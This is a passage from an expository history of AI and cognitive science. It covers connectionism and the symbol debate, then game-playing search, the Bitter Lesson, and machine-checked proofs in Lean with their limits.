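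Within five years the connectionist movement was large enough to annoy people. Much of the attention went to *Parallel Distributed Processing*, two volumes published in 1986 by the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland and their colleagues. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) wrote that meetings of the Cognitive Science Society had begun to look like "connectionist pep rallies". Newell had placed the knowledge level directly above the symbol level, and if the connectionists were right, minds might not have a symbol level.

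### How to train a hidden unit

The perceptron rule cannot train hidden units, because it needs a right answer for each unit it corrects and the training examples give right answers only for the outputs. Backpropagation solves this problem by calculating how much each hidden unit contributed to the error. Paul Werbos described the idea in 1974, and Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized it in 1986.

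The method needs units that respond smoothly. If a unit is either on or off, a tiny change in one weight usually has no effect, so it gives no clue about which way to go. A smooth unit turns its sum s into a value between 0 and 1:

σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Now every weight has a small effect on the error, which a program can calculate. Take the staircase lamp halfway through training. One switch is up, so the output should be 1. Two hidden units both have the value 0.8, and their weights to the output are 2 and −2. The sum is therefore 0 and the output is 0.5, which is too low. One step of backpropagation goes like this:

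1. Multiply the output's shortfall by the slope of its curve, which for a unit with value v is v(1 − v). This gives 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125.
2. Pass that signal back along each connection, multiplying by the weight and by the hidden unit's own slope, 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. One hidden unit gets 0.125 × 2 × 0.16 = 0.04 and the other gets −0.04.
3. Change each weight by the signal of the unit it leads to, multiplied by the value it carries. The weights from the raised switch change by 0.04 and −0.04, and both weights to the output rise by 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.1.

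(Programmers usually multiply all the changes by a small number so that the weights move slowly.) After many rounds with all four switch positions, the network may reach weights like these, where A and B are the hidden units:

A = σ(10x₁ + 10x₂ − 5)

B = σ(10x₁ + 10x₂ − 15)

output = σ(10A − 10B − 5)

| Switches up | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| One | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
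| Both | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

A comes on if at least one switch is up, and B only if both are. The output comes on when A is on and B is off, which is exclusive-or.

Backpropagation lacks the convergence theorem that Minsky and Papert had thought possible. It can settle on poor weights that any small change would make worse, even though much better weights exist. In practice it worked often enough for researchers to stop regarding hidden units as a dead end.

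### Learning to say "went"

The network that did most to start the argument over symbols appeared in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, Rumelhart and McClelland's chapter in the 1986 volumes. It had no hidden units and learned by Rosenblatt's old rule. The chapter challenged what looked like good evidence that people have rules in their heads. Children learning English first say "came" and "went" correctly, then sometimes say "comed" and "goed", and later return to the right forms. Few adults say "goed", so the child seems to have discovered the rule "add -ed" and applied it too widely. Children will also supply "ricked" as the past tense of "rick", a verb that a psychologist made up.

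Rumelhart and McClelland thought a system could behave as if it followed a rule without containing any statement of that rule. They borrowed a comparison with honeycomb, whose regular pattern comes from balls of wax pressing against one another.

They first showed the effect in a toy network with eight inputs and eight outputs. Each input pattern turned on one unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The right output was the same pattern with 7 and 8 exchanged, so that 2-5-8 became 2-5-7. The one exception, 1-4-7, stayed the same. After 20 rounds of training on just 2-5-8 and 1-4-7, the network got each output unit right about 90% of the time. Then they trained it on all 18 possible patterns, 17 of which followed the rule. After ten rounds it was treating the exception as regular, and it needed several hundred to get nearly everything right. Each weight helps to produce many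 patterns, so the regular ones outweigh the exception at first.

To turn the sounds of real verbs into units, they described each word by its overlapping groups of three sounds. "Came", for instance, consists of start-k-a, k-a-m and a-m-end. With 35 speech sounds there are 42,875 such groups, and connecting an input unit for each group to an output unit for every group would take nearly two billion weights. So they made each unit stand for a combination of three broad features, such as a vowel between two consonants that block the flow of air through the mouth. This took 460 input units for the verb and 460 output units for its past tense, with 211,600 weights between them. They also blurred the coding by turning on most of the units for similar combinations, so that what the network learned about one verb would carry over to verbs that sounded like it.

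| Stage | Verbs | Regular | Irregular | Training rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early training | 10 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Later training | 420, including the first 10 | 336 | 84 | 190 |
| Test | 86 new ones | 72 | 14 | None |

The network soon did well on the first ten verbs. When training expanded to include the other 410, it got worse at the common irregular verbs, and for about 20 rounds it favoured forms like "comed" over "came". It then slowly recovered, and by the end it made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

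The model also got more than 90% of the output features right for the new verbs. Rumelhart and McClelland then had it produce whole words, and counted any response above a certain strength. The correct form passed this threshold for 60 of the 72 new regular verbs, and for 48 of those it was the only response that did. For the new irregular verbs, the model produced "catched" and "digged", but also the correct forms "wept" and "clung". It also gave some answers that a child seems unlikely to give, such as "membled" for "mail" and "toureder" for "tour".

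The network resembled children in more than producing "goed". Preschool children often leave a verb unchanged in the past tense if it already ends in t or d, as adults do with "hit", and the network tended to do the same. One researcher had found that forms like "wented", which add the ending to a past tense, become more common as children get older, and they also became more common in the network as training continued.

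### What the errors prove

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince criticized the model in detail in 1988. Their most damaging objection was about the training. The model's errors began exactly when Rumelhart and McClelland switched from the first ten verbs, 20% of which were regular, to the full 420, 80% of which were regular. Pinker and Prince found no such jump in recordings of children's speech, where regular verbs were about half of the verbs the children used both before and after the errors appeared.

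Rumelhart and McClelland had already conceded that their training schedule exaggerated the change. They pointed out that children's vocabularies do grow explosively at some point, so the transition might look abrupt on a scale of years. But this does not answer the objection, because the toy network started getting the exception wrong when regular patterns suddenly outnumbered it, and a vocabulary can grow very fast without its proportion of regular verbs changing.

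Pinker and Prince had other complaints:

- The network received only sounds, so it could not give "ring" and "wring" different past tenses.
- Its coding could not distinguish *algal* from *algalgal*, two words in the Australian language Oykangand, because they contain the same groups of three sounds.
- It could learn to turn every word back to front, which no human language does to form a tense, as easily as it could learn to leave words unchanged.

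Connectionists replied that these were faults in one early model, and that they could give a network information about meaning, change the coding and add hidden units. In 1991 Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman trained a network with hidden units on an artificial vocabulary that stayed the same throughout. The network still went through periods of getting irregular verbs wrong after getting them right.

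Pinker's side then counted children's errors more carefully. A survey published in 1992 found that a typical child regularised only about 2.5% of irregular past tenses, a much smaller dip in accuracy than in the 1986 model. Pinker concluded that people use a rule for regular verbs and keep irregular ones in an associative memory, which may well work like a network. In a later experiment, adults added the regular ending to an odd-sounding invented verb like "ploamph" as readily as to "plip". But they were more willing to use an irregular form, such as "splung" for "spling", the more the invented verb resembled existing irregular ones.

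Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it unclear who had won, but judged that the study of language had absorbed the model's core ideas. Despite Pinker and Prince's objections, the 1986 model does show that a system with no stored rule can produce "goed", so a child who says "goed" does not necessarily have the rule. However, the model was a poor explanation of why children say it.

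### Only an implementation?

A defender of symbols could also accept all the networks' results but deny that they mattered. The British psychologist Donald Broadbent did this in 1985, in a comment on McClelland and Rumelhart's earlier network model of memory. Using Marr's levels, he argued that the network concerned only implementation. On this view, a psychological theory of memory is about what people compute, and the same computation could run on a network or on something else.

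Rumelhart and McClelland answered that their networks belonged to Marr's middle level, since they were proposals about the steps and representations that people use. They compared conventional theories, with their rules and schemas, to Newton's mechanics, and networks to quantum mechanics. Newton's laws are very good approximations for large objects, but a physicist has to go to the lower level to see where they fail.

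The past-tense model is a good case for deciding whether a network implements a symbolic program or is a rival to it. If the network merely implemented a program with one rule and a list of exceptions, its answers could be predicted from that program, whatever hardware it ran on. No such program would give "membled" for "mail". That answer comes from the way thousands of weights add up, so the network is a rival to the program. Broadbent's charge that networks are only implementations would fit a network built to run LISP, and a few researchers were building those too.

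In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn agreed with the connectionists that connectionist models are theories of thinking, although they agreed on little else. Fodor was a philosopher who had argued since the 1970s that people think in an inner language, and Pylyshyn had proposed levels that resemble Newell's. They observed that connectionists say what their units represent. A theory about how representations affect one another is a theory of thinking, so it can be wrong about how thinking works.

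### Symbols as an approximation

Smolensky worked out the comparison with physics most fully. In a symbolic model, he wrote, the symbols stand for much the same things as English words do. He called this the conceptual level. In the networks he described, a concept corresponds to the activity of many units, each representing some finer feature. The numerical laws connecting the units hold exactly, while descriptions in terms of concepts and rules are only roughly true.

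His own example was a network that answered questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as how the current changes when a resistance increases. Its connections acted as soft constraints, each of which favoured some combination of answers but could be outweighed by the others. Given a well-posed question and unlimited time, the network settled on answers that obeyed Ohm's law, so an observer could describe it as knowing and applying the law. If it had to answer too soon, or if the question contained a contradiction, it satisfied as many constraints as it could, and its answers could no longer be described in terms of laws.

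Newell had called the knowledge level an approximation whose failures the symbol level would explain. Smolensky agreed that it was approximate but thought the symbol level was also an approximation, so the explanation had to come from a level below both.

Smolensky still saw a role for rules. People write laws and scientific theories in words so that others can check them and beginners can use them, and he accepted that someone following written instructions is doing something like running a program. He was also frank about the weaknesses of neural networks. He wrote that it was "far from clear" whether they had enough computational power for high-level thought, and he noted serious gaps between the networks and what was known about the brain.

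McCarthy (1987), in *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism*, thought a level between neurons and symbols was plausible enough to explore. But he noted that the networks he knew of described the properties of one fixed object and had no obvious way to express a relation between two things, such as one animal chasing another.

### Dogs chase cats

That gap is where Fodor and Pylyshyn attacked. They thought the quarrel over the past tense had missed the point, because a symbolic machine can have all its rules wired in, with none written down. What it must have is structured symbols for the rules to act on. Their argument that minds need them goes roughly as follows:

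1. Anyone who can think that dogs chase cats can also think that cats chase dogs, and the same is true of countless other pairs of thoughts. They called this systematicity.
2. It is too regular to be an accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. The explanation is that the two thoughts have mental representations made of the same parts in different arrangements, and that mental processes respond to the arrangement.
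4. In a connectionist network, units are related only by their effects on one another. A unit that stands for a whole thought has no parts that stand for dogs or cats.
5. At the level of thoughts, therefore, the mind is not a connectionist network.

They illustrated the fourth step by comparing two machines that infer "A" from "A and B". The symbolic machine has a single rule, which is to write "P" wherever "P and Q" appears. This works for any two statements because the longer expression literally contains the shorter one. The network has a unit labelled "A and B" and a connection from it to another unit labelled "A". The labels are for human readers and don't affect what the network does. With ten statements there are 45 pairs, so the network needs 90 connections, and none of them helps with an eleventh statement. Spreading each representation over many units does not solve the problem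 by itself, because a pattern spread over a thousand units can still have no part that means "dogs".

The first step is hard to deny when applied to people who speak a language. A tourist with a phrase book can know how to say one of the sentences about dogs and cats and not the other, but nobody knows their native language that way. Fodor and Pylyshyn extended the claim to animals with less support. They had no experiment, but they bet that no animal could learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle and yet be unable to learn the reverse.

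The third step has a weakness that they did not adequately address. A programmer can easily write a symbolic program that accepts "dogs chase cats" and rejects "cats chase dogs", so structured symbols make systematicity possible but do not guarantee it. A defender of symbols has to add the assumption that the mind's grammar treats "dogs" and "cats" as the same kind of part, and a connectionist may ask to make a similar assumption.

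Fodor and Pylyshyn ended their paper with four options for connectionists. They could deny that thoughts have structure, accept the structure but keep mental processes purely associative, present their networks as implementations of symbolic machines, or settle for explaining only part of the mind. Later writers usually turn this into a dilemma, as McLaughlin (2009) does in *Systematicity redux*: if connectionists cannot explain systematicity, their theory of the mind fails, and if they explain it with a network that implements an inner language, they have not offered an alternative to such a language.

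According to *Connectionism and the language of thought*, some connectionists refused to choose because they thought the supposed regularities were spurious. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) objected to the fourth step instead. Connectionists had been trying to build structured representations into networks since at least 1981, so the two sides could not really have disagreed about whether to have them.

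### Smolensky's answer

The best-known attempt to escape the dilemma is Smolensky's tensor product representation. It assigns a pattern of numbers to each word and to each role in a sentence, then multiplies every number in a word's pattern by every number in its role's pattern. The pattern for the whole sentence is the sum of the results for all its words.

Suppose "dogs" is (5, 1) and "cats" is (1, 2), while the role of chaser is (1, 1) and the role of the one chased is (1, −1). Four units are then enough to represent who chases whom. (The verb would have a role of its own, which would take more units.)

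| Representation | Values of the four units |
|---|---|
| Dogs as chaser | 5, 5, 1, 1 |
| Cats as chased | 1, −1, 2, −2 |
| Sum: "dogs chase cats" | 6, 4, 3, −1 |
| "Cats chase dogs", built the same way | 6, −4, 3, 1 |

The two sentences have different patterns, and the words can still be recovered. In "dogs chase cats", the average of each pair of numbers gives the chaser: (6 + 4)/2 = 5 and (3 − 1)/2 = 1, which is "dogs". Half of each difference gives the one chased: (6 − 4)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which is "cats".

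Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that this was not enough. When a symbolic machine writes "dogs chase cats", the symbol for dogs is on the tape and can cause things to happen. But no part of 6, 4, 3, −1 is the pattern for "dogs". Other numbers could add up to the same pattern, and parts that are only imagined have no effects.

Reversing the signs of the second and fourth numbers turns "dogs chase cats" into "cats chase dogs", and it would do the same for foxes and hens. This single operation depends on the structure of the sentence, as Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded, but it doesn't separate out the words. It looks like a real alternative to manipulating symbols, unless we call anything with this ability a symbol system.

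In practice, the scheme needs many units. If a word takes 100 numbers and a role takes ten, a simple sentence needs 1,000 units. Nesting that sentence in another, as in "Mary thinks that dogs chase cats", takes 10,000, and each further layer multiplies the total by ten. Somebody also has to choose suitable patterns for the roles. Smolensky therefore showed that a designer can make a network systematic, but not whether a network would become systematic through training. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) listed half a dozen networks that people had put forward as answers to the challenge, and found it generally unclear whether they met it.

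### A hundred steps to a thought

Newell gave his own view of networks in *Unified Theories of Cognition*, his book of 1990. He set out the processes of the mind by how long they take, with each level roughly ten times slower than the one below:

| Time | Process | Newell's name for the range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | A single neuron fires | Biological |
| 10 milliseconds | A neural circuit operates | Biological |
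| 100 milliseconds | The simplest deliberate act | Cognitive |
| 1 second | A simple mental operation | Cognitive |
| 10 seconds | A small task | Cognitive |
| Minutes to hours | Ordinary tasks and plans | Rational |

People can do something recognisably intelligent, such as answering an unexpected question, in about a second. A neural circuit needs about ten milliseconds for each operation, so there is time for only about a hundred operations in a row. Connectionists had used a similar calculation to argue against programs that carry out many thousands of instructions one after another.

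Newell accepted the limit but drew a different conclusion from it. If there are so few steps, the brain must start using symbols very early, getting from a symbol to the stored information it stands for in around ten milliseconds. It must also search its memory in parallel, as Soar does when all its matching rules act at once. A network might be a good way to build such a memory, so Newell could welcome networks as an account of the levels below symbols. He saw no reason for networks to replace symbols.

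Newell also argued that symbols are necessary. Any small region of a brain or computer can hold only a limited amount of information, so a process working there will sometimes need something stored elsewhere, and a symbol gives it access. This argument is stronger than the 1975 one, which relied on the lack of rival theories, because it starts from a physical limit. It shows that brains must have some way to fetch or send information over a distance. But a signal from one part of a network to another might do that without behaving much like a symbol in LISP, which a program can copy, compare and store inside other expressions.

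The table also helps with a problem from 1980, when Newell could not say in advance where knowledge-level predictions would work. He now expected them to work best in the rational range. Someone with an afternoon to plan a journey can use most of what they know, so their knowledge and goals explain the result. A decision made in half a second also depends noticeably on how the underlying machinery works. If this is right, a child's "goed" is evidence about that machinery, but very weak evidence about whether people have a knowledge level.

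### Doing without representations

Fodor and Pylyshyn made fun of how varied the people who had taken up connectionism were. Some were philosophers who wanted to get rid of beliefs and goals, and others thought computer models had never explained what beliefs are about. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, was in the second group. He had been criticising AI since the 1960s and doubted that symbols could ever capture ordinary human skill. An experienced driver slows down on a wet bend without checking a list of facts about bends. Dreyfus argued that any such list would need further facts about when each item mattered, and those facts would need others.

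Newell summed up Dreyfus's objection as the claim that nobody can analyse the context of human action into discrete elements. He left it out of his history, calling it "a nonissue as far as AI is concerned", but he prefaced the phrase with "unfortunately". He meant that AI researchers had answered Dreyfus many times without engaging with that point, and that it would be a new issue if they did.

Dreyfus got part of what he wanted from neural networks, which could learn a skill from examples without a list of facts. He still doubted that they would generalise as people do. Many rules fit any set of examples, as they did for the red and black objects given to ID3, and a network might pick one that no human would find relevant. He suspected that a network would need something like a human body and human needs to find the same things relevant as we do.

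Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, rejected stored models of the world for practical reasons. In "Intelligence without Representation" (1991) he argued that robots like Shakey spent too long building a description of the room and planning inside it. A robot could look at the room instead and use the world as its own best model. Brooks named his first robot of this kind Allen, after Newell. It had three layers of control:

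1. The lowest layer moved the robot away from anything its sonar found nearby.
2. The next made it wander in random directions.
3. The highest picked out a distant place and headed for it, while the lower layers went on dodging obstacles.

Each layer in Brooks's robot was a set of simple machines that passed numbers to one another, and no part of the robot held a map or a plan. Brooks insisted that this design was neither connectionism nor German philosophy, by which he meant the tradition that Dreyfus drew on.

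An observer might say that Allen wanted to reach the far corner and knew that a chair was in the way. This description predicts the robot's path fairly well when everything relevant is within sonar range. It fails when the robot would need to use something it cannot sense, such as the fact that somebody will lock the door at six. David Kirsh made a similar objection in his 1991 reply to Brooks, "Today the earwig, tomorrow man?" He argued that much of what people do depends on things that are absent, in the future or in somebody else's head, and that a system has to represent these in some way for them to affect its behaviour.

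### Can knowledge rest on weights?

Newell defined knowledge by what an observer can ascribe to a system, and his definition does not mention symbols. By that definition, the past-tense network knew after training that the past tense of "come" is "came". Newell separately hypothesized that only a symbol system could support a knowledge level, mainly because symbolic programs had succeeded and nothing else had worked.

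Smolensky's networks suggest that a table of weights can also replace the symbol level in explaining why knowledge-level predictions fail. The weights explain "membled", though they are much harder for a person to follow than a list of steps in a search.

Newell's test for missing knowledge, which allows a system any amount of processing, is harder to apply to neural networks. The past-tense network adds up its weights once and stops, so running it longer would change nothing. Such a network knows only what it can work out quickly, so the distinction between knowledge and access, on which Newell based his account of representation, almost disappears. The distinction reappears only in networks that can use their results as new input and keep processing.

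The hardest requirement is that an agent use everything it knows for every goal it has. Someone who learns that a bridge is closed will drive home another way, warn a friend who is coming to dinner, and expect the tunnel to be busy. A symbolic program can do this because it stores the fact once, where any process can access it. A network trained to choose routes might learn to avoid the bridge without getting any better at warning people about the closure.

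This is the demand for systematicity, applied to action as well as thought. Nothing in the mathematics of networks prevents a network from meeting it, and Smolensky's construction suggests how a designer might begin. But the networks of the early 1990s each did one narrow job, such as forming past tenses or answering questions about a single circuit. None had enough goals to test whether a fact learned for one goal would be available for the others.

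## 1997–2026: search and knowledge after machine learning

Programmers wrote most of the knowledge in early chess programs and expert systems by hand. Machine learning provided another source of knowledge, which changed the dispute over search and knowledge. Games provided the clearest early evidence, because researchers could count the positions a program examined and the games it won.

### Deep Blue

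In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. Its special-purpose chips examined an average of 126 million positions a second during the match. Newell and Simon had doubted this brute-force approach in 1975.

Deep Blue also contained a lot of chess knowledge. Its designers, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, gave its evaluation function about 8,000 features, such as a rook on a file with no pawns in its way. They set their weights mostly by hand, and grandmasters helped prepare its opening moves. The match showed how far an enormous search could take a program with hand-built knowledge, but it did not show that search could work without knowledge.

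### How a network steers a search

The same approach failed at Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead leads to about 240 trillion positions (250⁶), compared with 1.8 billion in chess. Counting pieces also helps little, because a stone's value depends on other stones all over the board. Nobody had managed to write a good evaluation function for Go by hand.

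AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, learned to evaluate Go positions. One of its networks estimated how likely a strong player was to choose each move, and DeepMind first trained it on about 30 million positions from human games. Another network estimated who would win from a position, and learned from games the program played against itself. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. AlphaZero followed in December 2017 and used a single network for both jobs. It started with only the rules and learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi entirely by playing itself.

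AlphaZero's search repeatedly tries out moves from the current position. Each time, it picks the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here P is the network's first impression of the move, as a probability, and n is how often the search has tried it. N is the number of tries for all the moves together. Q is the average rating of the positions that the move has led to so far, and we can measure it from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The number c controls how adventurous the search is. Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 16 tries:

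| Move | First impression (P) | Tries (n) | Average rating (Q) | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 11 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The search tries B next, although A has the better average, because it has tried B much less often. It then uses the same rule to choose Black's reply, White's next move and so on, until it reaches a position for the first time. The network rates that position, and the rating goes into the averages of all the moves that led there. If the rating is 0.05, B's average falls to 0.37 and its score to 0.64, so the search goes back to A. When time runs out, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

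Unlike alpha-beta pruning, this rule can neglect a good move because the network rates it poorly. Marsland saw the same risk in selective search. In the one game AlphaGo lost, Lee made a move that the program had given about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played.

The network let AlphaZero play very strong chess while examining far fewer positions than Deep Blue:

| Player | Source of chess knowledge | Positions examined in three minutes |
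|---|---|---|
| Human master | Study and play | About 100 per move |
| Hitech (1980s) | Mostly programmers | 30 million |
| Deep Blue (1997) | Mostly programmers | 23 billion |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Playing itself | 14 million |

The figures for the machines assume that each ran at its usual speed for the full three minutes. They understate how much computation AlphaZero used, because its network did much more arithmetic for each position than a hand-built evaluation function does. AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 against Stockfish, a leading conventional program that examined almost 900 times as many positions. Critics complained that the match conditions had handicapped Stockfish. In a longer match under more normal conditions, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew 839.

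During AlphaZero's training, search and knowledge improved each other. The network learned to predict which moves the search would select, and the better network made the next search more effective. Soar's chunking also stored the results of search as knowledge, but a chunk applied only where its conditions matched, whereas AlphaZero's network could evaluate any position.

DeepMind also measured how much search still contributed to AlphaGo Zero, the version of AlphaGo that learned without human games. Its rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. A player rated 400 points higher should score about ten times as much as the opponent, so with a gap of 2,130 the version without search would almost never win. But in 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind trained a large network to play chess without search, and it reached grandmaster level in fast games against people. The network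 is an extreme case of what Newell called preparation. It had learned from 10 million games in which Stockfish, a chess program that searches, had rated the moves, so its knowledge came from another program's search.

### The Bitter Lesson

In March 2019 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), published a short essay called "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that AI researchers keep building their own understanding of a subject into their programs. This is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off. Meanwhile computing gets cheaper, and other researchers overtake them with a general method that can use more of it. Sutton named two such methods, search and learning, and took his examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

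The essay supports what Minsky and Papert had called the power strategy for building intelligent systems over the approach of the expert-system designers, who spent years getting rules from specialists. But it does not show that a finished system can do without knowledge. AlphaZero needed to search only a tiny fraction of the positions Deep Blue searched because its network had learned so much about chess. Feigenbaum's claim that a program's power comes mainly from its knowledge therefore holds up quite well, as long as experts don't have to supply the knowledge.

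Rodney Brooks, whose robots had worked without stored models of the world, replied within a week in "A Better Lesson". He argued that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. For example, the designers of the networks that transformed computer vision knew that a cat can appear anywhere in a picture, so they made the networks use the same small detectors everywhere. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who has long criticised pure neural approaches, had made a similar point about AlphaZero in 2018. People had built in its ability to search a tree of moves, so the program did not learn it.

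Both replies are correct, though Sutton could answer that these built-in parts are very general. Tree search works for many games, while Deep Blue's 8,000 features are useless outside chess. (This makes Deep Blue an awkward example of his lesson.)

A more serious difficulty is that search and self-play need a quick and exact way to tell what works. A chess program can play millions of games against itself because the rules determine who won. A medical program can't try millions of treatments on a patient with meningitis, so it has to learn from records of what doctors did, or from a simulation built with medical knowledge. The lesson is therefore most convincing where a computer can test its own answers.

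### A model proposes and a checker verifies

Mathematics has such a test. In a formal proof, every step is basic enough for a computer to check. Mathematicians write these proofs in languages such as Lean. De Moura's *Lean* (2026) describes the language as having a small trusted kernel. The kernel accepts or rejects a proof regardless of whether a person, a search program or a neural network wrote the steps.

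AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, combined AlphaZero's way of learning with a method as old as the Logic Theorist, in which a program generates candidates and tests them. A network proposed proof steps in Lean and learned from whether Lean's checker accepted them, as AlphaZero had learned from winning or losing games. In July 2024 AlphaProof and a separate geometry program scored 28 points out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which met the silver-medal standard. People had first translated the problems into Lean.

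A year later, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. The model, a neural network trained on text, wrote its proofs in ordinary prose without a formal checker to correct its steps. Experts marked the proofs as they would a student's.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it had results on roughly one in eleven. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by its ChatGPT Pro service. The company released versions of many of the proofs in the Lean language and planned to add more as it obtained them. About 45% of the manuscripts had some Lean code, according to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked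 in Lean* (2026).

For many of these results, then, the formal check came after the proof or has not yet been done. The company Axiom's system instead translates a problem into Lean and develops the proof there, while a separate checker verifies every step, as Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) explained.

### What a checked proof guarantees

OpenAI withdrew three of its manuscripts, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. A proof checker such as Lean catches this kind of mistake, which a tired reader can miss. Human mathematicians make such mistakes too. When Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof fills tens of thousands of pages, it found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

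A checker also lets people accept proofs that are too long for anyone to read. In 2026 Claude, a language model from Anthropic, took 11 days to produce a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. Lean's kernel can check the proof, although Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician whom Anthropic asked to look at it, ran out of memory on his own computer and had to borrow a much larger one.

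However, the kernel checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Somebody still has to make sure that the statement means what the mathematicians intended. The Xena post gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3,

aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement and would reject only an attempt to prove it. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof.

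Some formal statements are much harder to check than others. One OpenAI paper takes 199 pages to prove a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, but Leech and colleagues noted that its formal statement is only nine lines long and uses a standard definition. To check the statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a careful reader would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions. A formal statement can also be correct but cover less than the paper does. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code proves some other result and never states the main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed otherwise.

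Software raises the same problem. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described how Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Engineers already tested these libraries by feeding them huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes, but such tests can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. There are 2⁸⁰ possible inputs of just ten bytes, and a machine that tried a million a second would need about 38 billion years to try them all.

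Claude turned existing tests into formal statements, proved that the compiled programs would not crash on any input below 64 megabytes, and found and repaired hundreds of bugs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, reported that the proofs total about 180 million lines. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) pointed out that the guarantees apply to 239 test programs running on a mathematical model of a processor and operating system. They do not show that a library gives the right answers, or that a program that uses it differently is safe.

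A long proof can still require people to trust only a much shorter text. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google project to verify the messaging software Signal, in which AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proof rests on about 26,000 lines that describe the processor and the properties to prove, so a person needs to examine one line for about every 250 lines of proof.

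A checker does not by itself add to human understanding. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) expected mathematicians to do all sorts of new things with the ideas in the 372 results, if and when they understood them. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI similarly called its manuscripts on a later set of discoveries "a form of raw research data" and recruited outside experts to organise groups to study them.

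### Hybrids, or networks with tools?

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with symbolic methods. In a 2020 lecture, the computer scientist Henry Kautz classified such systems by how their neural and symbolic parts are connected. In AlphaGo, a symbolic search calls a neural network to evaluate positions. Kautz thought the opposite arrangement, in which a neural network calls a symbolic reasoner, had more promise.

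Many systems now combine neural networks with symbolic methods. In 2025 Marcus argued that recent language models had "accidentally vindicated" neurosymbolic AI, because they did better on some tests when they could write and run code. On this reading, networks supply good guesses, symbols supply exactness, and neither is enough alone. Claude's software proofs are a strong example, because 180 million lines of plausible reasoning would be of little use to an engineer without the proof checker.

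The competing view is that the symbols are a tool. A network that checks its work in Lean is still a network, just as a mathematician who uses Lean has not changed how her brain works. The October manuscripts support this view better than the software proofs do, because the model could find a proof in prose before anyone had a Lean version of it. But the model's training may have depended on automatic checkers, as AlphaProof's did, and OpenAI's announcement gave no details about it.

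One way to compare the two readings is to consider each case without its symbolic part. AlphaGo Zero loses 2,130 rating points without its tree search, so the search is clearly part of the player. Without Lean, OpenAI would still have had its 722 manuscripts, but readers would have had less reason to trust many of them. "Neurosymbolic" covers both cases, but an argument that one vindicates hybrids does not automatically apply to the other.

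Psychologists have also used a hybrid to revive the kind of model that Newell and Simon built by hand. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) examines puzzles in which people see a few pairs of coloured grids, work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. To find programs that reproduce people's wrong answers, the researchers started with a program for the right rule, had a language model suggest small edits, ran each edited program, and kept those that gave exactly the same wrong answer as the person.

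On one set of puzzles, an exhaustive search through more than 16 million single-line edits reproduced 26% of the wrong answers, while the language model's suggestions, which could change several lines at once, reproduced 52%. The model's knowledge of plausible mistakes replaced much of the search. However, LeGris and colleagues acknowledged that matching a person's answer does not show how the person arrived at the rule.

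Newell's defenders can also argue that a model that works in prose uses symbols even without a checker, because it writes down words, reads them back and builds on them. This fits part of the physical symbol system hypothesis well, since the written text is a store of expressions that the system can create and change. But the network that chooses each word might still work without symbols.

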